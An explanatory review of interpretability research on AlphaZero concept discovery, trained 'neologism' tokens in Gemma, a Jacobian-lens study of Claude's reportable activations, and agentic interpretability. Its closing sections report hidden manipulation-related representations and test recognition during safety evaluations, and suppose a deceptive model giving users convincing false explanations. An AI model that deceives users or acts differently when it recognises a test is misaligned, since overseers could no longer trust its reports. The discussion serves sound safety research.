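Probes can only find concepts that someone has already written down. Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero for concepts without human labels in a 2023 preprint, whose journal version is *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025). They assume that a concept is a direction in a layer's activation space and that it motivates a plan, meaning a deliberate sequence of moves.

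They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. The idea that decides such a position probably emerged late in training. For each position, they took the line of play that the search chose and a line that it rejected, and solved

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ for every step t.

Here z_t⁺ and z_t⁻ are the activations at step t of the chosen and rejected lines, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Keeping this sum small sets most entries to zero, which reflects the idea that a concept should contain nothing irrelevant.

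Suppose a layer has three units and each line has two steps:

| Step | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1, 2) | (1, 1, 3) | (2, 0, −1) |
| 2 | (4, 2, 2) | (2, 3, 1) | (2, −1, 1) |

The constraints as written also allow a vector of zeros, so suppose the chosen line must score at least 1 point higher. Both (0.5, 0, 0) and (0.4, −0.4, −0.2) meet this requirement at each step. The absolute values add up to 0.5 for the first and 1.0 for the second, so the first is the solution.

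AlphaZero may also choose a line because it avoids something, such as losing a piece. For these cases, Schut and colleagues reverse the inequality. They also add rejected lines that branch off at later moves, which leaves fewer possible solutions. They ignore pairs of lines that the search rated about equally.

Even with these additions, the constraints are weak. If the lines were ten steps long and rejected lines branched off at five points, there would be about 50 constraints on a vector with 16,384 entries. As with CAVs fitted to random images, some vector would almost certainly satisfy them even with the chosen and rejected lines swapped, so the method depends on the steps that follow.

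### Testing whether another network can learn the concept

The first filter tests whether a concept can be taught. For each vector, the researchers collect prototypes, which are positions where the vector separates AlphaZero's chosen line from a rejected one at every step. The student is the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that picks the same best move as the final version in fewer than 20 percent of these positions. The researchers train the student to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and test it on the rest.

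In the examples the researchers show, the student needed only 50 passes through a small set of prototypes to reach a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 iterations of ordinary self-play. Training on a stronger player's games should help whatever the concept, so the researchers also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Those students improved significantly less.

However, the students who trained on prototypes also did better than the others on random test positions, perhaps because prototypes are more instructive than average positions. Only the extra improvement on a concept's own positions is evidence that the student learned that concept.

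This filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidate concepts, slightly more than the 96 percent Kim gave in her talk.

### Comparing AlphaZero's games with human games

The second filter is novelty. To decide which layers to search, Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network and counted the independent directions that each set of activations covered. In layer 19, the count was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. In layer 23, which belongs to the part that chooses moves, the counts were 6,771 and 6,544. In the raw input, they were almost equal, at 728 and 730. The researchers take these results as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games don't.

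They then try to rebuild each concept vector twice, once from a limited number of directions, k, taken from the human games and once from k directions taken from AlphaZero's games. The novelty score is the squared error with the human directions minus the squared error with AlphaZero's.

Suppose k is 1 and the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8). If the human direction is (1, 0), the closest match is (0.6, 0), with a squared error of 0.64. If AlphaZero's direction is (0.8, 0.6), the closest match is about (0.77, 0.58), with an error of 0.08. The novelty score is the difference between the two errors, 0.56. A concept passes only if AlphaZero's directions give the smaller error for every k the researchers try.

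The second filter removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

The score compares a vector with what happens in grandmasters' games, so it doesn't quite measure whether an idea is new to people. A grandmaster may know an idea without playing it. Schut and colleagues note that people play to beat a particular opponent, who may be short of time or energy, while AlphaZero trains to play optimally. The search for concepts also used AlphaZero's own games, which gives AlphaZero's directions an advantage. Scoring familiar concepts from the same games would show how large that advantage is.

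The count of directions has a similar weakness. AlphaZero's games may combine familiar features in unusual ways, and the network could turn those combinations into new directions even though the raw input covers no more directions than before.

### Four grandmasters

To find out whether people could learn the concepts, the researchers recruited four grandmasters, all of whom held or had held world championship titles. The study had three phases:

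1. The players chose moves in a set of positions.
2. They saw the same positions again with the continuations AlphaZero preferred.
3. They chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts.

Each player worked on a different set of three or four concepts, with four positions per concept in each test. The researchers divided the positions between the first and third phases at random. They gave no verbal explanations and didn't tell the players which concept a position belonged to. Kim says they did this to avoid the possible failures of explanation methods, and that the approach relied heavily on the players' ability to work out the concepts themselves.

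An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Player | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players went from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51, or from 25 to 47 percent. The figures for player 4 are slightly inconsistent. The journal article reports a gain of 6 percentage points, which fits 7 of 16, but 7 of 15 would be a gain of 9 points. The preprint's percentages, 38 and 44, also fit 7 of 16.

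Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Kim still considers the result remarkable, because coaches can spend weeks, months or sometimes years teaching players of this strength one new thing.

### The queen sacrifice

One of the concepts includes a position from early in a game. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, which follows the usual advice to bring pieces into play and control the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop to g5 instead. In the line it calculated, Black attacks the bishop by moving a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. The resulting position is the same as the one after the grandmaster's move, except that Black's pawn is now on h6.

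A few moves later, White lets Black capture the queen and gets only a knight and a bishop in return. By the standard values, White gives up 9 points for 6. Kim told her audience that people rarely do this, and only for an immediate gain such as checkmate. Here there is no such gain, and White continues to develop pieces. According to Schut and colleagues, White is better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, and White would be lost without that pawn there.

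A second position for the same concept looks different. AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king, which opens the position and gains space. The grandmaster, who had missed the ideas in both positions, called the pawn move "not natural." On this concept, the grandmaster improved from 0 of 4 in the first phase to 2 of 4 in the third. Kim's statement that grandmasters who trained on the concept improved by 50 percent appears to refer to this result.

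Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive aims, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. They concede that it may not be clear what the two positions have in common. To learn more, they built a graph connecting the vector to concepts that people have names for, and found positive links to gaining space and recapturing pieces.

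Both descriptions would fit a lot of strong chess. One possible reason is that the concept has no short human description, as one would expect of a concept in M−H. Or the vector may group together positions that have little in common. The example doesn't show which explanation is right, but it does show that AlphaZero found a plan the grandmaster had missed.

### Other explanations for the gains

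The journal article reports a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 positions per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error seems too small. The changes add up to 11 positions over 13 concepts, with eight increases, three zeros and two decreases. Even the least varied combination that fits, five gains of 2, three gains of 1 and two losses of 1, gives a standard error of about 0.32.

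With that figure, chance would produce an average gain or loss this large about 2% of the time, so the result would still be significant, but less clearly. The calculation also treats the results for different concepts as independent, although they come from only four people. If each player had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved one time in 16.

Schut and colleagues say the study is only a proof of concept because it had so few participants, and that statistical conclusions would require a larger one. They also acknowledge that the positions may have varied in difficulty. Dividing the positions at random prevents systematic bias, but with four positions per concept in each phase, chance could still affect the results a lot.

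A larger study would also need a control. The grandmasters spent considerable time on positions where AlphaZero's answer was often surprising, so they may have learned to look for surprising moves in general or become used to this kind of test. The experiment with networks included a control by training some student networks on random positions, but no grandmaster studied random positions.

The researchers reply that top players routinely look for non-obvious ideas, so this kind of priming should affect them less than weaker players. That is plausible, but player 1 matched none of AlphaZero's 12 moves at first, and so could have improved a lot from a general hint. A player who learned only that AlphaZero tends to play quiet, unnatural moves would have learned something from the machine, but not the specific concepts the method found.

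Top players are hard to recruit, so it would be good to also test each player on concepts that the player doesn't study in the second phase. If scores on those concepts rose as much as scores on the studied ones, practice or priming would probably explain the improvement.

The study also did not check whether a player's idea matched the vector. A player can find AlphaZero's move for a different reason, or understand the plan but choose another good move that is marked wrong. The players described their thinking, but for privacy reasons the researchers did not publish individual solutions.

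A more direct test would be to show a player two versions of the queen sacrifice position, one with Black's pawn on h6 and one without, and ask in which one the sacrifice works. A player who had learned only that AlphaZero often sacrifices material would probably recommend the queen sacrifice in both.

Finally, even if a controlled study showed improvement, that wouldn't prove that a concept came from M−H, because people can also get better at applying ideas they already know. Schut and colleagues write that parts of the concept behind the queen sacrifice were familiar from other contexts, but that the combination surprised people. They count new connections between existing concepts as part of M−H. Under this broad definition, the study gives some evidence that people can learn from M−H, but much less evidence that AlphaZero has basic concepts that are alien to people.

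### Work since the preprint

Schut's doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025), presents the chess study as the full application of a four-stage procedure: decide what an explanation should achieve, locate the knowledge in the model, verify that it influences the model's behaviour, and translate it into a form people can understand. The third stage matters here because the two filters show only that a vector picks out useful positions and resembles AlphaZero's games more than human ones. AlphaZero could still have chosen its move for another reason that correlates with the vector.

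*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines a different network, a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Human concepts such as control of the centre could be read from its early layers with up to 85 percent accuracy, but from deeper layers with only 50 to 65 percent. The researchers describe this as a drift towards "alien representations."

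The accuracy figures alone don't establish that reading. The last layers only have to produce a move, so the network may use a concept early on and then discard it. The deeper layers might also represent the same concept in a form that is harder to detect with the methods used. In AlphaZero, by contrast, probe accuracy for many concepts stayed level in the later layers. To show that the transformer's deep layers contain new concepts, researchers would have to find some and test whether they help another player, as the AlphaZero study tried to do.

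Schut and colleagues suggest that future work on AlphaZero give players more time and let them try their own moves to see how the program responds. A player who preferred the bishop on e3 could then find out what goes wrong without the pawn on h6. The researchers also say their approach could be used to discover concepts in other systems, but they did not test this.

The method would need changes to work in science or medicine. The search for vectors relies on a record of the lines AlphaZero chose and rejected, and a program that only outputs a diagnosis produces no such record. Checking what people have learned would also be harder, because a doctor who agrees with the program more often may just be copying its mistakes. Researchers would have to compare the doctor's new decisions with what later happened to the patients.

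## Creating new words for concepts that people and models do not share

The grandmasters in the AlphaZero study learned from example positions and had no names for the concepts behind them. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people need names for machine concepts and for human concepts that machines represent differently. They call these new words neologisms and want both people and language models to use them.

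### The argument for neologisms

Hewitt and colleagues treat understanding and controlling AI as a single communication problem. Someone who asks a model for a "good" answer needs to know which answers the model rates as good, and needs a way to tell the model what they mean by the word.

Familiar words make this harder because they invite confirmation bias, as the label "sentiment neuron" does. Hewitt and colleagues suspect a similar problem with safety. They ask why, if researchers had already found a model's concept of safety, the teams that train frontier models wouldn't be using it instead of or alongside better training data. The question is fair but is weak evidence, because a team may prefer data for its cost or reliability. Google also now uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

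A word also has to be at a useful level of detail. People would almost never use a word for the exact placement of the chairs around a particular table, while "thing" applies to so much that it conveys little. "Doomscroll" lies in between. Hewitt and colleagues compare a complete account of a network's mechanisms to the word for the chair placement, and tests of its outputs alone to "thing". Ordinary words reach a useful level because speakers keep some and drop others over many years. A word that a researcher adds to a model hasn't been through that selection, so it could easily be too narrow or too vague.

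Finally, people can combine words. Once English speakers have the word "house", they can form "houseboat" and "courthouse". Someone who knows that a model's version of "good" matches theirs except for length could ask for answers that are good in the model's sense, but short.

A name alone doesn't explain a concept. Hewitt and colleagues think neologisms should refer to concepts that people can't yet grasp alone but can learn with help. They borrow this idea of what is learnable from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky.

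### Training a single word

A language model keeps a table with one vector, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. When a token appears in a prompt, the model looks up its embedding and passes it to the first layer. Adding a neologism takes four steps:

1. Add a token to the vocabulary and give it a starting embedding, for example a copy of an unrelated word's.
2. Put the new word into otherwise ordinary prompts, such as "Give me a ___ answer".
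3. Pair each prompt with a preferred response, which shows the concept, and a rejected one, which doesn't.
4. Adjust the new embedding to favour the preferred responses, and keep the rest of the model fixed.

In symbols, training finds the embedding E_w that minimises the average of

L(x, y_c, y_r),

where x is the prompt, y_c the preferred response, y_r the rejected one and L a loss that is lower when the model favours y_c.

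A loss that only compared the two responses could go wrong. Suppose both start with a probability of 0.04, and training lowers the preferred one to 0.02 and the rejected one to 0.001. The preferred response is now 20 times as likely as the other, but the model has become less likely to write it. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, the follow-up to the original proposal, therefore add a second term to the comparison:

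−log σ(β log [p_new(y_c) / p_old(y_c)]).

p_old and p_new are the preferred response's probabilities before and after the change to the embedding, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the ratio affects the term. With β = 1, the term is 0.69 if the probability stays the same, 0.41 if it doubles and 1.10 if it halves.

Because the rest of the model stays fixed, a prompt without the new word produces the same behaviour as before. The user chooses where in a sentence to put the word. In soft prompting, a related technique, the learned vectors go in front of every input and do not need to be interpretable.

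Researchers can use the method to teach a model a human concept by choosing preferred responses that fit what people mean. They can also learn a machine concept by choosing responses that reflect something the model does, then using the new word in prompts to work out what it has come to mean.

### Length, variety and "good"

Hewitt and colleagues tried this in three small experiments with Gemma, a family of open models from Google.

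The first neologism concerned response length. It replaced the word "ensure" in prompts that asked for 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words. On the test instructions, the base model never met these limits, but many responses did with the neologism. The prompts still stated the desired length, so the new word mainly made the model follow an instruction it had not been following. The test used the same two ranges as the training, so it doesn't show whether the word would help with a request for 1,500 words, for example.

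The second experiment tested a neologism meant to make responses more varied. A stronger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was given up to four earlier answers to an instruction and wrote a different one, which became the preferred response. The researchers then asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guesses have a 1 − (8/9)¹⁰ = 69 percent chance of finding the right number within ten tries. Gemma strongly favoured 5 and 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20 percent chance. The neologism raised Gemma's chance substantially.

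That is a clear improvement on a toy task, but a user could get the same result by asking for all nine numbers. A better test would be whether using the word makes poems or solutions to a hard problem more varied without lowering their quality.

The third experiment is the only one that conveys a concept from machine to human. Hewitt and colleagues sampled several Gemma responses to each instruction and had Gemma score them. They then trained a neologism, written as good with a small m, on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses. When asked for an "extremely good" tiramisu recipe, with the neologism in place of "good", Gemma answered effusively. It refused when asked for an "extremely not good" one, although the training had not included any negations. In 50 samples of each kind, Gemma scored its "extremely good" answers 3.8 out of 5 on average and its "extremely not good" answers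 3.2.

The negation suggests that the word can combine with ordinary language. But the difference of 0.6 points could come mostly from refusals. If refusals scored 1 and all other answers scored 3.8, refusals in about a fifth of the "not good" samples would produce it. The comparison also lacks prompts with the ordinary word "good", which might have separated the scores just as well.

It is also unclear what people learned from the new word. Hewitt and colleagues report that refusals were often the lowest-scoring responses, but they could see that in the scores they had used for training. The three experiments adequately demonstrate that the method runs, but they provide hardly any evidence for the larger claim that people can't understand AI with existing words.

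### Asking a model what its new word means

The follow-up tested the method more thoroughly on Gemma-3-4B-IT. For each of seven simple concepts, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues had a stronger model write three responses to each of 700 questions, and trained one word on them. They also asked Gemma what the word meant, and call its answer a self-verbalization. The training had not included any descriptions of the word. After training on incorrect answers, for example, Gemma wrote that the word's responses showed "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

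A model can easily invent such a description, so they introduced a check called plug-in evaluation. They replaced the new word in the prompt with the description and measured whether the model's behaviour changed in the same way. To write the longer descriptions, they asked Gemma twelve questions, some of which had it describe the responses the word produces or plan one. Gemini-2.5-Flash then condensed Gemma's answers into a single instruction. They also tested one-word synonyms that Gemma suggested.

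The table shows how much of the gap between ordinary answers and the training examples each prompt closed. In the single-sentence case, ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the training examples 1.2, so a prompt that closed 98 percent of the gap produced answers averaging about two sentences.

| Concept | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
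| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentences | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The descriptions worked well for most concepts, but they weren't purely Gemma's own. The questions included the request that triggers the new word, so Gemma's replies could show the behaviour as well as describe it, and Gemini could have worked out the instruction from the behaviour itself. The researchers suspect this happened with "like". They could measure the effect by giving Gemini ordinary answers written with the new word, without questions about its meaning, and testing the instruction it writes from them.

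Plug-in evaluation also doesn't check whether a description is precise. The instruction for wrong answers was to reply with random words or strings of characters and avoid complete sentences. It scored 127 percent, probably because such replies are even more obviously wrong than the training examples. But it would give a reader a poor idea of the concept, which was simply an incorrect answer.

When Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of its word for single-sentence answers, one suggestion was "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced the average length of its answers from 42.9 to 15.8 sentences. The word also shortened answers from Gemini-2.5-Flash, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that has the effect in models but whose meaning seems to people unrelated to the concept.

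This result came from an informal experiment, and the word may not be so alien, since a person asked for "a lack answer" might also guess that something should be missing from it. Some other words had similar effects. "Text" closed 60 percent of the gap, although "record" closed none of it. Showing that "lack" is special would require measuring how much a random noun in the same place shortens an answer, and how people respond to the same request.

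Many of the other synonyms seem to come from the starting embedding. The word for frequent use of "like" started as a copy of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". The word for short answers started as "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. Training embeddings for the same concept from several unrelated starting words would show which synonyms reflect what the embedding learned.

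### Harder concepts and combinations

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues also trained new words for five *AxBench* concepts, one of which was "words related to islands". The new words scored between 1.54 and 1.91 on the benchmark's scale from 0 to 2, and four of the five did about as well as a prompt that described the concept in English. Because the training examples were produced using the English descriptions, this shows that a neologism can replace a description, but it doesn't show that a neologism can express something a description can't.

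A more demanding test combined three words, which stood for short responses, responses with more numbers, and responses to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. The last is closer to a machine concept, since people cannot easily judge it by reading. The test compared the new words with few-shot prompting, which put five training examples into the prompt. When a request included several concepts, the score was the harmonic mean of their success rates.

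| Request | Few-shot prompting | New words |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.922 | 0.736 |
| Numerical | 0.977 | 0.969 |
| Likely | 0.281 | 0.667 |
| Short and numerical | 0.570 | 0.548 |
| Short and likely | 0.699 | 0.697 |
| Numerical and likely | 0.195 | 0.370 |
| All three | 0.387 | 0.482 |

Few-shot prompting scored higher than the new words on four of the seven requests, though three of those margins were small. The new words were clearly better for "likely" alone and for two of its combinations.

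Part of that advantage probably comes from length. When asked for a "likely" answer, the model gave short responses 63 percent of the time and met the "likely" criterion 67 percent of the time. With "numerical and likely", those shares fell to 4 and 24 percent. But length doesn't explain all of the advantage, because with "numerical" alone, about as few responses were short and only 10 percent met the "likely" criterion, so adding "likely" still helped.

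### What a model can report

Self-verbalization assumes that a model can put into words what influences its behaviour. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) tested this on Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5, and found that only a small part of the activations seems to be available for such reports.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, extends the gradient idea behind TCAV. TCAV measures how a small change in one input's activations affects one class score. The J-lens measures how such a change affects the model's current and later outputs, and averages the result over 1,000 prompts. This gives a matrix J for each layer. For activations h, the lens then computes

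softmax(W_U norm(J h)),

where norm rescales the vector, W_U turns it into one score per token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into shares. The tokens with the highest scores are words that the activations tend to make the model say at some point. The model need not be about to say them. When Claude copied a sentence about a painting after an instruction to concentrate on citrus fruits, the lens showed "orange".

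The lens also gives each token a direction in the layer. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the activations that can be built from a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. They split individual concept vectors into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside typically accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of a vector's variance.

To find out which part of the activations affects what the model reports, the researchers asked it to think of a sport, for example, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the activations for its chosen item with those for another. Swapping only the parts inside the J-space moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials. Swapping only the parts outside it, scaled to the same size, did so in 5 percent, and in none when the researchers also kept the concept from re-entering the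 J-space.

In another test, they told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it detected. When they added the J-lens direction for a word such as "lightning", the model named that word in most trials. Adding a concept's remainder rarely produced a correct report, even at several times the strength.

Some of this follows from the design of the lens, which selects directions by their effect on the model's words. Still, the contrast between 59 and 5 percent is evidence that changing a concept inside the model and getting the model to report it are different things. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, Claude still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts when researchers blocked its J-space. A model could therefore follow a new word without being able to describe what the word means. That might be why the word for frequent use of "like"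 worked so much better than its description, though nobody has tested this on Gemma.

The lens is poorly suited to finding concepts that lack a word, because each of its directions belongs to an existing token. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that it misses concepts that take several tokens to name, and they describe extensions for such words and phrases, but these also start from existing language. Neologism training can start from a behaviour that nobody has a word for, but someone still has to work out what the new word means.

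### Whether existing words are enough

Critics can reply that people often understand new ideas through longer combinations of familiar words, so interpretability needs better descriptions rather than a larger vocabulary. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a description may exist for any concept, but say it could be long and cumbersome. Someone who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one would find it hard to talk about houses, and harder still to talk about houseboats.

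This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it doesn't show that they are necessary. If a long description is available, people can understand the concept from it and give it a short name without training an embedding. The follow-up's results also mostly support the critics, since English descriptions closed 83 percent of the gap on average, compared with 92 percent for the new words. People already had these concepts, so a stronger test would use a concept from M−H that people fail to grasp from a description and then learn with the help of a new word.

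Kim gives another reason for doubt in *Explaining AI explainability* (2025), Conor Griffin's interview with her and Neel Nanda. She argues that AI systems work so differently from people that we shouldn't assume they package information as human language does. This is a reason not to take a model's written reasoning as a full account of its computation, and it applies equally to a model's explanation of a neologism, which is also in ordinary language.

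### Complete maps and exact mechanisms

Other researchers prefer an exact account of the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, describes the field's aim as completely specifying a network's computation, possibly in a form as explicit as pseudocode. A complete map of a model's features and their functions would, in principle, include concepts that nobody has named.

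Hewitt and colleagues reply that this won't scale to large models. They add that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and still don't understand the worm. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a wiring diagram doesn't include the function of each part, which the proposed map would add. Researchers can also record every activation in an artificial network and rerun it with any change they like, which biologists can't do with a worm.

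The worry about scale is more convincing, especially because sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains that his team at Google DeepMind has moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards methods it can test on measurable tasks linked to safety. This supports the doubts about complete maps but not the case for neologisms, which would have to pass the same kind of test.

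A more general objection to neologisms is that every abstraction leaves something out. Hewitt and colleagues answer that no level of detail is obviously right. One could describe a model by its layers, its units, its code, the silicon it runs on or even the atoms in the silicon, and hardly anyone thinks atoms would help. Hewitt and colleagues add that the search for exact mechanisms is one-way communication, because it looks for human concepts in machines.

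The example of atoms doesn't answer the objection. The network's arithmetic already determines its output scores, which is a principled reason to stop there. The claim about one direction is also too strong, because researchers use sparse autoencoders to steer models as well as read them, as Hewitt and colleagues themselves note.

How much detail a new word can leave out depends on the consequences of missing that detail. Suppose a word describes a model's behaviour correctly in 999 cases out of 1,000. That would be excellent for someone who wants better recipes, but the remaining case may be the only one that matters to someone checking whether a rare phrase makes the model write harmful code.

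### Interpretability through dialogue

If a model can discuss a new word, it might also help teach it. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, which Kim wrote with Hewitt, Nanda and others, proposes that models take an active part in explaining themselves. It defines agentic interpretability by three features:

- The model offers help without waiting for the right question.
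- The explanation develops over several turns of conversation.
- The model keeps track of what the user knows and misunderstands, and the user forms a better picture of the model.

In the interview with Griffin, Kim compares this to teaching, since a teacher does better when they know what the student doesn't know. In the paper's hypothetical example, a chess program with a language model's abilities detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It introduces a concept called "super_chess_37", sets puzzles for it and answers the player's questions. The grandmasters in the real study also solved puzzles for each concept, but received no verbal explanations and couldn't ask AlphaZero questions.

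The proposal is a position paper with no experiments. Conversations are also hard to evaluate. Two users with the same question may have very different conversations, and the explanation depends on what each user says. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that this makes results hard to reproduce, and that a fluent explanation may not match the computation behind an answer. Kim and her co-authors suggest using language models in place of people for some tests, but they still consider it essential to measure results on real tasks, such as whether developers find faults faster. They also suggest that the model end the conversation with a summary that others can check.

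A misleading model would defeat the method more directly, because it could use what it knows about the user to choose the most convincing false explanation. Kim and her co-authors concede that agentic interpretability may not be the right tool for such models, and that methods that inspect the network directly may suit high-stakes uses better. They argued in 2025 that people had a chance to catch up because most advanced models did not consistently show severe deception.

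Later evidence casts some doubt on that assumption. Gurnee and colleagues found concepts such as leverage and manipulation in the J-space during safety evaluations, even when the model's output didn't mention them. Words such as "fake" sometimes showed that the model had recognised the test. Removing those representations could bring out otherwise hidden malicious behaviour. Someone who had only talked to the model could have missed this.

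Kim and her co-authors also suggest changing something inside the model while talking to it, then comparing its explanation with the change. They liken this to surgeons talking to patients during brain surgery. The implanted-thought test is a simple version, because the researchers know the right answer. But its results also show that a wrong answer would be hard to interpret, since a model that doesn't mention a change might be hiding it or might be unable to report on that part of its activations.

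Researchers could test the objection directly by training a neologism on known examples and letting one group of people discuss it with the model. A comparison group would see only sample answers. Both groups would then judge which new answers fit the word. If they did equally well, the conversation added nothing. Repeating the experiment with a model trained to describe the word wrongly would show how often people notice the error.
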